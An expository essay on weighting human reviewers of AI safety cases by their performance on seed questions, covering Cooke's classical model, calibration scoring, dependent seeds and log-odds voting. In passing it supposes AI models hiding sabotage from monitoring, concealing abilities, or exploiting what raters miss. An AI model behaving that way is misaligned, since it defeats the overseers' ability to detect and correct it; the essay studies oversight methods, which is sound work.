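# Weighting Human Overseers by Their Performance on Questions with Known Answers

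## Why weight judges by questions with known answers

Performance weighting is a method for combining several judges' opinions on a question that nobody can answer yet. The organiser first asks the judges other questions, to which the organiser has the answers but the judges do not. Judges who do well on these get more weight on the open question. Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the most systematic version, the classical model, in 1988, and risk analysts have since used it in fields from volcanology to public health. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace the wider practice to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in 1975 made the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgment and found that its experts differed widely. People who oversee AI systems now face a similar difficulty.

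Suppose an AI company wants to use a new model internally to write code and run experiments. Its staff have written a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. The argument rests on the claim that the company's monitoring would catch the model if it tried to sabotage its work. Five outside reviewers each give a probability that the argument is sound. A former employee of the company answers 95 per cent, a professional evaluator of AI models 90, a professor of machine learning 80, a forecaster 60 and a security engineer 25. The decision is due in two weeks. No test will settle the question by then, because a model skilled at hiding sabotage might pass the same tests as one that does no sabotage.

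Disputes like the one in this imaginary case do happen. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that the AI company Anthropic had written in February. METR accepted the conclusion that a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development was very unlikely, but did not think the report's evidence was enough to establish it. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Access to confidential data does not always help. METR used such data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted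 had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on any way to measure how likely a more powerful AI system is to work against the people in charge of it.

The imaginary company could choose among its reviewers by credentials, which would favour the professor's estimate of 80 per cent, or by confidence, which would favour the former employee's 95. A vote would pass the argument by four to one, because four reviewers put its chances above half. The company could also ask the reviewers to rank one another, or count their citations. Colson and Cooke observe that, in practice, expert panels usually ask the public to trust their credentials. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise lists expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs. These are sensible criteria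 for choosing a panel, but they help little when two qualified and independent people disagree.

A track record would be more relevant, but none of the five has one, and hardly anyone has a record of judging whether monitoring would catch a deceptive model. Seed testing is an attempt to produce such a record on demand. Suppose the company has run ten exercises in which its engineers planted sabotage in ordinary work and counted how much of it the monitoring missed, and it has never published the counts. Each reviewer estimates the ten counts, and the company compares the estimates with the actual counts before deciding how much weight to give each reviewer's opinion of the safety case.

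### Questions, quantiles and weights

A seed question is one whose answer the organiser knows, or will soon know, but the judge does not. An example is "What share of the planted sabotage did the monitoring miss in the March exercise?" The target question, such as "Would the monitoring catch this model?", is the one the organiser wants answered, and nobody can check its answer in time.

Good seed questions are hard to find. They should come from the judges' own field and closely resemble the target questions, and the judges must not be able to look up the answers. Colson and Cooke suggest drawing them from forthcoming reports, unpublished data and unusual subgroups of existing data. In one study they describe, on invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 seed questions and 41 target questions. The seed questions asked for figures that government agencies had not yet released,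 such as the commercial fish catch in 2006. The experts had to guess these figures, and were expected to know roughly how accurate their guesses were.

For that reason a judge in this tradition gives a range of values with probabilities, usually as three quantiles. The security engineer, asked about the March exercise, might answer 2, 10 and 30 per cent. The middle number is the median, so the engineer thinks the true share is as likely to be above 10 per cent as below it. The engineer also sees a 5 per cent chance that it is below 2 per cent and a 5 per cent chance that it is above 30, which leaves a 90 per cent chance that it is in between. Judges use numbers because words are hard to score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, qualifies many of its claims with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", and nobody can compare "somewhat unlikely" with a run of outcomes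 until someone attaches a probability to it.

A judge is calibrated when things happen about as often as the judge's stated probabilities imply. Over ten seed questions, about one true value should fall outside a calibrated judge's 90 per cent ranges. If five fall outside, the judge is probably overconfident, though bad luck is possible with so few questions. Calibration alone is not enough, because a judge can avoid misses by giving wide ranges. A range from 3 to 90 per cent will usually contain the truth but gives the company almost no information. Cooke's scoring rules therefore reward narrow ranges as well as calibration.

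Pooling means turning several opinions into one. Judges can do it themselves by discussion, or the organiser can do it by arithmetic, most simply with a weighted average:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights w add up to 1.

If the five reviewers are weighted equally, their pooled probability that the safety argument is sound is 70 per cent. Performance weights depend on how the reviewers answered the seed questions. If the forecaster earned a weight of 0.6, the security engineer 0.4 and the other three zero, the pooled probability would be 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 25 = 46 per cent, so the argument would be judged more likely unsound than sound.

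Equal weighting is a serious alternative. It needs no seed questions and lets the independent errors of different judges partly cancel. It also avoids the risk that the company hands the decision to two people who were lucky on ten questions. Performance weights are worth the extra trouble only if they reflect real differences in skill that matter for the target.

### Where human judgment enters the oversight of AI

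Developers rely on human judges during training, well before anyone writes a safety case. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which a model performs tasks, human raters say which results they prefer, and the developer uses those preferences as a signal to improve the model. Errors in the preferences therefore become errors in the signal. The agenda gives the example of raters who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. If most of them prefer a tidy program that fails to an ugly one that works, training will reward the model for writing tidy programs that fail. Hiring more raters of the same kind won't correct an error they share, but finding the few who notice the failure might.

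Scalable oversight is the study of methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge well unaided. The term's meaning has changed as the technology has developed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight in training, and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Many of the methods replace a hard judgment with easier ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) surveys several methods, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge learns things it would otherwise miss, and iterated amplification, which splits a hard evaluation into simpler problems that people can supervise and then recombines them. These methods still need a judge, and some judges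 will be better than others.

Judgment also matters in approval decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommended safeguards for releasing a model, and senior management could approve or reject the advice. Demand for such judgments is growing. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Engineering standards help determine how much assurance is enough for cars and aircraft software. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves.

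They also show that small differences between judges can have large effects. They took a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and treated the components as independent. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole, a reviewer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. A reviewer with 95 per cent confidence in each would have only about 70 per cent confidence in the whole. Few people can tell by introspection whether they are 95 or 99 per cent sure of something, and a short set of seed questions is barely enough to distinguish the two either.

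### Three kinds of target

The company's question, whether the argument is sound, bundles together several questions that differ in how anyone could ever find out the answer.

The answers to some questions will be known later, such as whether the model causes a reported security incident in its first six months. In the Great Lakes study, the experts' forecasts of fish catches and fishing expenditure in 2025 were of this kind. An organiser can eventually test the weights on such questions by checking whether the judges with high seed scores came closer to the answers. The test needs many questions, because one outcome reveals little. A model with a 10 per cent chance of causing an incident will most likely cause none, and a reviewer who put the chance at 1 per cent will then seem just as accurate as one who put it at 10. Still, the case for seed testing is strongest for questions like these,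 because its failures will eventually show.

Other answers exist but may never be checked. The Great Lakes experts also estimated what the 2006 and 2025 figures would have been if ocean-going ships had never brought invasive species into the lakes. Some estimates may be better than others, but nobody will observe the lakes without those species. Colson and Cooke cite the view that the ideal subject for expert judgment is a quantity measurable in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. Much of a safety argument also consists of claims that may never be checked. Anthropic's August report includes the claim that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment (harmful aims at odds with the developer's) that the company has failed to notice. An incident could reveal such misalignment, but a year without incidents would not rule it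 out. The UK agenda assumes that the quality of an AI system's output is knowable in theory even when nobody can discern it at once, so its raters too can be right or wrong without anyone finding out. Seed testing can support the weighting of judges on such questions only indirectly, because the organiser must argue that the questions resemble ones whose answers somebody has been able to check.

There are also judgments with no agreed standard of correctness. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six of them spent about a day a week for three months examining a Google DeepMind safety case, whose main claim was that the Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The document did not define severe harm, and Google DeepMind had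 written elsewhere that society should decide what counts. The reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Once they had set that threshold, the chance of crossing it became a factual question, which some judges may well answer better than others. Where to set the threshold and how much risk of crossing it to accept were still not factual questions. A seed question about acceptable risk would need an answer key, and a high score would show mainly that the judge agrees with whoever wrote the key. Seed testing therefore gives a company little or no reason to let its best-calibrated forecaster decide these matters.

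### The question of transfer

For the factual targets, weighting depends on transfer, the extent to which performance on seed questions predicts performance on target questions. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in twenty, listeners can be 95 per cent confident in the next one, provided that the past record is a guide to future performance. That condition is easy to accept for weather, because tomorrow's forecast is much like yesterday's. It is less clear that how accurately a reviewer estimates the amount of planted sabotage the monitoring missed predicts how well that reviewer will judge a model that may be hiding its abilities.

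There are reasons to hope that good performance on seed questions carries over to target questions. Knowing the limits of one's own knowledge may be a fairly general habit, and a person who understands how monitoring failed in past exercises probably understands something about how it could fail again. The main reason for doubt is that seed questions must have answers, so they come from the parts of a field where somebody has managed to measure something, while target questions come from the parts where nobody has. A judge who does well on the seeds through familiarity with the data could still do badly on the targets through lack of imagination. The six reviewers of the Google DeepMind case met the same gap in judging the model, and they considered what the tests showed about the tested tasks separately from what they showed about behaviour in deployment. Colson and Cooke also warn that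 the people who must act on a result will reject the weights if they do not believe that the seeds resemble the target.

Nobody can measure transfer on questions that are never answered, so the evidence has to be indirect. Mathematical models can show under what conditions seed scores should carry over, but not whether real judges meet those conditions. Analysts can compute weights from some of an old expert panel's seed questions and test them on the rest, but this out-of-sample test still uses only seed questions. The few field studies whose target questions were later answered come closer to measuring transfer directly. In controlled experiments, the researcher knows every answer and can compare track record with credentials, confidence and other signs of a good judge. Forecasting tournaments follow the same people for years, so researchers can test whether skill at short-range forecasts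 lasts at long range. Companies that pay people to label data have long mixed in items with known answers to catch careless workers, a practice more relevant to large pools of raters than to small panels of experts.

Evidence from AI oversight itself is the most relevant and the hardest to get. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes calibration against ground truth as a key unresolved challenge in estimating AI risks, and adds that groups of human experts diverge on these topics. Experiments in which people judge AI answers that the researchers can check supply some of the missing evidence. The UK agenda raises the possibility of giving poorly calibrated raters less weight in training, but a model that learns from its raters' approval may also learn what they fail to notice. A rater's old seed scores may then no longer describe how well that rater judges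 the new model, a complication that did not arise with fish catches and that the experiments leave open.

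## How the classical model turns seed answers into weights

In Cooke's classical model, an expert's weight is their statistical accuracy score multiplied by their information score. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, trace the model's name to an analogy with classical hypothesis testing, which measures how surprising the data would be if a hypothesis were true. In this analogy, each expert is a hypothesis, and the data are the true answers to the seed questions.

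### Sorting the true answers into bins

An expert's three quantiles for a seed question, at 5, 50 and 95 per cent, divide the possible answers into four bins. The expert's own probabilities for the bins are

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The security engineer's answer about the March exercise (2, 10 and 30 per cent) gives four bins: up to 2 per cent, from 2 to 10, from 10 to 30, and above 30. If the true figure was 14 per cent, the analyst puts a mark in the third bin. The analyst then marks the bin containing the true value for each of the other seeds. Dividing the number of marks in each bin by the number of seeds, N, gives the observed frequencies s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄).

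Statistical accuracy depends only on these frequencies. A true value just above the 95 per cent quantile counts the same as one ten times as large, and the distance between the median and the truth does not count. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that such distances are hard to average because seeds come in different units. Ignoring distance can change which panel scores better. In a study of Dutch office rents that Cooke and Goossens describe, the equally weighted panel had medians slightly closer to the true rents than the performance-weighted panel did, but its statistical accuracy was much lower, 0.06 against 0.33, because only 4 of the 16 rents lay above its medians.

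Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 target questions. They also recommend that the seeds have exactly the same format as the targets. They cite two studies in which experts who did well at giving quantiles tended to do worse at judging how quantities depend on one another, so even a small change of task can make a seed score useless.

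### Statistical accuracy

The analyst next measures how far the observed frequencies are from the expert's probabilities, using a quantity known as relative information:

I(s; p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄).

I(s; p) is zero when s equals p and grows as they diverge (an empty bin contributes nothing). Some divergence will arise by luck. If the expert's probabilities are right, the seeds are independent and N is large, the statistic 2N·I(s; p) follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The analyst uses this distribution to find the probability that luck alone would produce a divergence at least as large as the one observed. This p-value is the expert's statistical accuracy.

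Suppose experts A and B each answer ten seed questions. The four bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values for A, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 for B. So two true values lie outside A's 90 per cent ranges and six lie outside B's, while a calibrated expert would expect about one.

For A, with s = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1):

- I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444
- 2N·I = 20 × 0.0444 = 0.89
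- statistical accuracy = 0.83

For B, with s = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3):

- I = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 1.0751 − 0.3244 = 0.7507
- 2N·I = 20 × 0.7507 = 15.01
- statistical accuracy = 0.0018

A's 0.83 is the best possible score on ten seeds, because nobody can have half a true value in each outer bin. A perfect score of 1 takes at least 20 seeds. The same formula gives these results for some other ways in which ten true values can fall:

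| True values in the four bins | 2N·I(s; p) | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.0018 |

The score falls by a factor of eight when an expert goes from two misses to four, and by a factor of more than fifty from four to six. Ranges that are too wide lower the score much less, and an expert whose ranges always contain the truth still gets 0.55. With ten seeds, then, the score detects serious overconfidence much better than excessive caution.

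The score is also poor at ranking good experts. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who gave identical 90 per cent ranges on ten seeds and differed only in four medians, which for one expert equalled the true values exactly. Because the model counts a true value that equals the median as falling below it, that expert's tally was 1, 6, 2, 1 and the score was 0.39. The other expert scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that a gap of 0.44 between two scores well above 0.05 is no reason to call one expert much better. They add that the statistic's real distribution on ten seeds is quite far from chi-square, so the p-values are rough.

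Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, accept that the approximation can detect only large differences, but say that large differences are usually present. Results from panels run before 2006 support their claim, since 73 per cent of 322 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05.

### Information

The information score, which guards against needlessly wide ranges, measures how concentrated an expert's answers are. The analyst turns the three quantiles into a full distribution by spreading each bin's probability evenly across the bin. The outer bins need end points, and the usual rule is to take the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, then extend it by 10 per cent at each end. For percentages the analyst can simply use 0 to 100. The information score on one question is the relative information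 of the expert's distribution with respect to a flat one over the same interval:

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

where r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the interval that the bins cover. The security engineer's bins cover 0.02, 0.08, 0.20 and 0.70 of the interval from 0 to 100, which gives 0.046 + 0.777 + 0.365 − 0.132 = 1.06. The average over all the seeds is the engineer's information score.

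Hanea and Nane give example scores on the same interval. Quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, and doubling the width to 30, 50 and 70 lowers the score to 0.55. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, despite spanning three times the width of 40 to 60, because the expert puts 45 per cent of the probability between 15 and 17. The score therefore measures how far a distribution is from flat, which is only loosely the same as how narrow it is. It also depends on the other experts' answers, which help to set the interval, so information scores are not comparable between panels.

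### Combining the scores

The combined score, which serves as the expert's weight before rescaling, is

w = statistical accuracy × information score, if statistical accuracy is at least α, and 0 otherwise,

where α is the cut-off. Suppose that A's information score is 0.5 and B's is 1.5, so B is three times as informative. With the cut-off at zero, A's combined score is 0.828 × 0.5 = 0.414 and B's is 0.0018 × 1.5 = 0.0027. Dividing each by their sum gives A 99.4 per cent of the weight and B 0.6 per cent.

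Accuracy dominates the weights by design. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, calls the accuracy score "fast" and the information score "slow", because large changes in an expert's answers change the information score only modestly. A's accuracy score is about 460 times B's, so B would need an information score of about 230 to match A's weight. The highest among the 322 experts that Hanea and Nane examined was 3.81. The information score therefore mostly separates experts who are about equally accurate. Putting accuracy first is sensible if confident error is the main danger, as it is for a company relying on a safety case.

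The weights then go into a linear pool, a weighted average of the experts' whole distributions. Suppose that on a target question A gives a 50 per cent chance that a new model's sabotage would escape the monitoring less than a tenth of the time, and B gives a 5 per cent chance. The pooled probability is 0.994 × 50 + 0.006 × 5, or about 49.7 per cent. Equal weights would give 27.5 per cent.

The analyst still has to choose the cut-off. Cooke treats the pooled distribution as one more expert, scores it on the same seeds, and picks the α that gives it the highest combined score. In practice, the analyst drops the experts one at a time, starting with the least accurate, and keeps the best-scoring pool. This often leaves very few experts. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert received all the weight.

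Cooke replies that an expert with zero weight has not been rejected, because a smaller group already captures what that expert could contribute. Hanea and Nane add that every expert helps set the intervals over which the distributions spread. In a study of melting ice sheets, removing one zero-weight expert from the panel lowered the pooled expert's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. They present this as proof of that expert's value, but it could equally be a warning that the result depends on details of the procedure.

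The optimisation can also produce a poor result. In a defence study with 13 seeds, three experts tied for the highest possible accuracy, 0.928. A cut-off on accuracy cannot separate tied experts, so all three entered the pool, which scored worse than they did individually. Removing a particular one of the three from the panel restored the score.

An analyst could instead search directly for the weights that give the pooled expert the highest score. Cooke and Goossens tried this on real data and found that the weights no longer reflected how well each expert had done. In the office-rent study, a pool of the first and third portfolio managers would have scored higher than the first alone, but it would have left out the second manager, who was more accurate than the third (0.15 against 0.02). The cut-off rule forbids skipping a better expert in favour of a worse one. The resulting weights lose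 some fit to the seeds, but experts can understand them and have little reason to game them.

### Global, item and non-optimised weights

The calculation above produces global weights, which use each expert's average information score over all the seeds and give the expert the same weight on every question. Item weights instead use the expert's information score on each question, so an expert counts for more on questions where they give a narrow range and for less where they give a wide one. The analyst can compute this score for a target question because it does not require the true answer. Both kinds of weight also have a non-optimised version, in which the cut-off is zero and every expert keeps some weight.

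Item weights let people have less influence on questions they know little about. But they also give more influence to someone who is wrongly confident about the target question, whose answer nobody can check, and only that person's accuracy on the seeds limits the damage. Cooke mentions anecdotal evidence that item weights do better as experts get more training in giving probabilities. Results so far are mixed. Hanea and Nane reanalysed 74 studies and found that optimised item weights gave a more informative pooled expert than optimised global weights in 57 per cent of cases, but a more accurate one in only 21 per cent. For the bachelor's thesis *Cooke's Classical Model*, de Nooy (2025) removed experts and seeds one at a time in 49 studies and found that both versions of item weights and the optimised global weights were more stable than equal weights or non-optimised global weights.

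### Rewarding honest answers

Experts who know how the analyst will score them might misreport their beliefs to get a higher weight. A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts get their best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. Some natural rules are not strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster's reward is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurs, and they think rain is 70 per cent likely. Reporting 70 per cent gives an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting 100 per cent gives 0.7, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

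The classical model's weight is strictly proper only asymptotically, as the number of seeds becomes large. Cooke and Goossens explain this with a thought experiment. An expert who has given quantiles for very many questions learns how the scoring works and is allowed to relabel the quantiles, for instance by calling the 5 per cent quantiles 10 per cent quantiles. The expert maximises the expected weight by choosing the labels that match the expert's true beliefs.

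The statistic 2N·I(s; p) grows with N whenever the stated probabilities differ from the true frequencies. With enough seeds, an expert who misreports therefore expects to fall below any cut-off, while an honest expert expects an accuracy of around one half, however many seeds there are. Cooke's proof assumes that experts regard the seeds as independent draws with the same bin probabilities. It also requires an information score that stays between fixed positive limits and a cut-off above zero, so it doesn't cover non-optimised weights.

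Real panels have ten or twenty seeds, too few for the theorem to apply. An expert may gain slightly by making the ranges a little too narrow, since this raises the information score and the extra misses may not show up in so short a test. Making the ranges far too narrow is still likely to lower the expert's overall score, as B's result shows.

Nane and Cooke object to scoring experts question by question with an ordinary proper scoring rule, such as squared error, and adding up the scores, because such rules reward honesty without measuring quality. Suppose an expert gives a probability of one half for heads on each of 100 coin tosses. The squared error is 0.25 on every toss, so the total is 25 whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. Yet 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that the expert was wrong about the coin. To detect that, the analyst has to compare the whole set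 of forecasts with the whole set of outcomes, as the classical model does.

Their other example is less one-sided. Two forecasters each make 1,000 rain forecasts, spread evenly over ten probabilities from 5 to 95 per cent. For the first, it rains exactly as often as forecast in every group. For the second, it rains on 1 per cent of days in every group below one half and on 99 per cent in every group above it. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong, yet the average score on the Brier rule, a form of squared error on which lower is better, is 0.18 against 0.34 for the first. Nane and Cooke take this as a fault in the rule. But anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would do better with the second forecaster, who almost always knows which days will be wet. An organiser looking for reviewers who can tell a sound safety argument from an unsound one might well prefer that ability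 to perfect calibration. (Methods for weighting yes-or-no judgments come up in the theory section.)

### Objections to using a p-value as a weight

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) summarises two criticisms made by Clemen (2008) and Flandoli and colleagues (2011). One is that statistical accuracy, used as a score, is not strictly proper, and the other is that choosing different seeds can noticeably change the weights. The first criticism is compatible with Cooke's theorem, which concerns only the long run.

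Another difficulty is that the classical model treats a p-value of 0.8 as twice as good as one of 0.4 when it computes weights. In ordinary testing, a researcher only compares the p-value with a threshold such as 0.05. The two experts with identical ranges, scoring 0.83 and 0.39, would get 68 and 32 per cent of the weight if they were equally informative. Cooke answers that the model borrows the language of testing only to measure how well the data support each expert's probabilities. That defence works for large differences, such as the one between A and B, but is weak for small ones, where Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into the numbers.

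A p-value also depends on the number of seeds. Suppose that A and B answer 20 seeds and their true values fall in the same proportions as before, 2, 8, 8, 2 for A and 6, 4, 4, 6 for B. Neither has got better or worse, but A's accuracy is now more than 450,000 times B's, up from 460 times with ten seeds. The additional seeds strengthen the evidence that B is miscalibrated. But a weight should reflect how useful an opinion is, and the additional seeds do not show that B's opinion has become a thousand times less useful relative to A's.

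The problem is most obvious when a whole panel does badly. In a study of political violence that Calleo reanalyses, all 15 experts scored below 0.001, yet the optimised weights gave one of them 98 per cent of the total weight. The standard software, Excalibur, has a setting called calibration power that reduces N in the formula, which spreads the weight more evenly. Hanea and Nane would use it only to compare studies with different numbers of seeds. They think equal weights are probably a much better choice than tuning this setting when every expert is very poorly calibrated.

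### Seeds that share a common driver

The chi-square curve applies only if the seeds are independent. Analysts seldom check this, and independence is often implausible because good seeds tend to come from the same source as the targets. The imaginary company's ten exercises all tested the same monitoring system. If that system had one flaw that no outsider could have expected, it would have missed more sabotage than usual in all ten, and the true values would fall high in every reviewer's ranges. A reviewer with a tally of 0, 1, 7, 2 would score 0.03 and look miscalibrated, even though the ten results were, in effect, a single surprise.

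Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts and counted how many scored below 0.05, which should be about 5 per cent. With independent seeds, between 3 and 6 per cent did. With the strongest dependence in the simulations, the figure rose to 14 per cent for 10 seeds, 25 per cent for 20, 57 per cent for 50 and 68 per cent for 100. The largest figures are for far more seeds than usual, but with dependence this strong, even the more ordinary 10 or 20 seeds make the test wrongly fail three to five times as many good experts as it should. Adding seeds makes the problem worse because the formula treats each one as independent evidence.

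Calleo's remedy starts with the effective number of seeds, N_eff, which is the number of independent seeds that would carry as much information as the actual ones. It equals the actual number of seeds, N, divided by a design effect, which measures how much dependence between seeds inflates the random variation in the bin frequencies. Among the simulations with 100 seeds, the one with the strongest dependence had a design effect of 7.86, so its seeds carried about as much information as 13 independent ones.

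The effective number also has a ceiling. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least ρ, measured on an underlying normal scale, then

N_eff < 3.684/ρ,

however many seeds the organiser adds. With a minimum correlation of 0.25 the ceiling is just under 15. The shared part of the surprise is the same in every seed, so it never averages out. An organiser who has reached the ceiling needs seeds from a different source.

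Calleo estimated the effective number in three real studies whose seeds measured similar quantities in several regions and periods:

| Study | Seeds | Effective number, main estimate | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 |

The ranges are wide because the data did not show how far the dependence extends, and the main estimates are based partly on a limit Calleo imposed.

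The simplest correction replaces N with N_eff, so the statistic becomes 2N_eff·I(s; p). Excalibur's calibration power does the same arithmetic, but analysts previously had no statistical basis for choosing its value. If A's and B's ten seeds were worth only six independent ones, B's accuracy would rise from 0.0018 to 0.029 and A's from 0.83 to 0.91, and A's share of the weight would fall from 99.4 to 91 per cent. Calleo also offers a more exact version, which simulates calibrated experts answering equally dependent seeds and counts how often they do as badly as the real expert. Under strong dependence, the corrections removed 58 to 94 per cent of the excess failures.

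Correcting for dependence between seeds also makes bad experts harder to detect. The simulations included an overconfident expert whose 90 per cent ranges were only 65 per cent as wide as they should be. Thirty independent seeds exposed this expert 65 per cent of the time. Thirty fairly dependent seeds, with a correction based on the true correlations, did so 34 per cent of the time.

To test how much the correction would matter in practice, Calleo recomputed 45 published studies assuming a design effect of 2. The share of experts scoring below 0.05 fell from 75 to 53 per cent, and more than a twentieth of the weight moved in 44 per cent of the studies. The top expert changed in only 9 per cent, since a common design effect does not change the ranking of experts. In simulations, pooled answers to new questions were about as good with the corrected weights as with the classical ones, or slightly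 worse, because the experts whom the classical score penalised too harshly were mostly bad ones anyway. The case for correcting is strongest when someone will use the score to judge a person, for instance to decide whether a reviewer is competent to sit on a panel.

If all the true values lie above the experts' medians, the seeds may come from an unusual year, or the whole field may hold the same wrong belief. No correction can fully distinguish these explanations using one set of answers. Calleo suggests using outside information, such as past values of the same quantities, to estimate how strongly the seeds are correlated. The imaginary company would need records from earlier monitoring exercises, or seeds from several monitoring systems with different weaknesses.

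## Theory: when skill on seed questions should carry over

The effect of performance weights is easiest to analyse when each judge gives a yes-or-no answer, for instance on whether a safety argument is sound. An exact formula then gives the best weights. Its assumptions are strict, and working out what happens when each one fails shows how much skill must carry over from the seed questions for the method to work.

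### The best weights for yes-or-no judges

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how people who share a goal but differ in ability should decide together, as the three department heads of a firm might have to. Suppose that judge i is right with a known probability pᵢ, that the judges' errors are independent, and that yes and no are equally likely before anyone votes. The rule most likely to reach the right answer is then a weighted vote in which judge i has the weight

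wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

This is the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, prove the same result.

The proof is short. If the true answer is yes, the probability of a given pattern of votes is the product of pᵢ for everyone who votes yes and 1 − pᵢ for everyone who votes no. If the true answer is no, the two factors change places. Because both answers were equally likely at the start, dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that the answer is yes:

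odds of yes = (product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over the yes voters) ÷ (product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over the no voters).

The group should answer yes when these odds are above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the odds are above 1 exactly when the yes voters have more total weight than the no voters. No other rule can do better, because this one picks the more likely answer for every possible pattern of votes.

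| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

A judge who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out that a negative weight amounts to reversing the judge's vote.

In the imaginary company's vote, four reviewers thought the argument sound and only the security engineer thought it unsound. If the engineer has an accuracy of 0.9 and the others 0.6 each, the engineer's weight of 2.20 exceeds the others' combined weight of 1.62. The probability that the argument is sound is 36 per cent, so the company should side with the engineer. Under this model, a simple majority of independent judges with an accuracy of 0.6 needs about 40 members to be as reliable as one judge with an accuracy of 0.9.

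Weaker judges can still be useful as tie-breakers. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* has an example with two judges whose accuracy is 0.9 and three whose accuracy is 0.6. The stronger judges get a weight of 1/3 each and the weaker ones 1/9 each, so the weaker judges decide only when the stronger two disagree. The panel is right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for either strong judge alone and 88 per cent for a simple majority. Log-odds weights would produce the same decisions, because the decisions depend only on which groups of judges can outvote which others. The organiser therefore doesn't need very precise weights.

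The assumption that yes and no start out equally likely is easy to relax. If three quarters of such safety arguments turn out to be sound, the company should add ln 3, or 1.10, to the yes side, which would reverse its decision. The company may also consider one mistake worse than the other. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* accounts for this by including the decision maker's preferences in the rule. If approving an unsound argument is nine times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the yes side needs a lead of at least ln 9, or 2.20, and a yes from one reviewer with an accuracy of 0.9 would be just enough to provide it.

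### When accuracy does not carry over

The formula also assumes that a judge is equally accurate on every item. Suppose that three judges have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 on the seeds. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first judge outvotes the other two and decides alone. If the accuracies carry over to the target questions, weighting is right 90 per cent of the time. A simple majority is right when the first judge and at least one of the others are right, or when the first is wrong and both of the others are right:

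0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.756 + 0.036 = 0.79.
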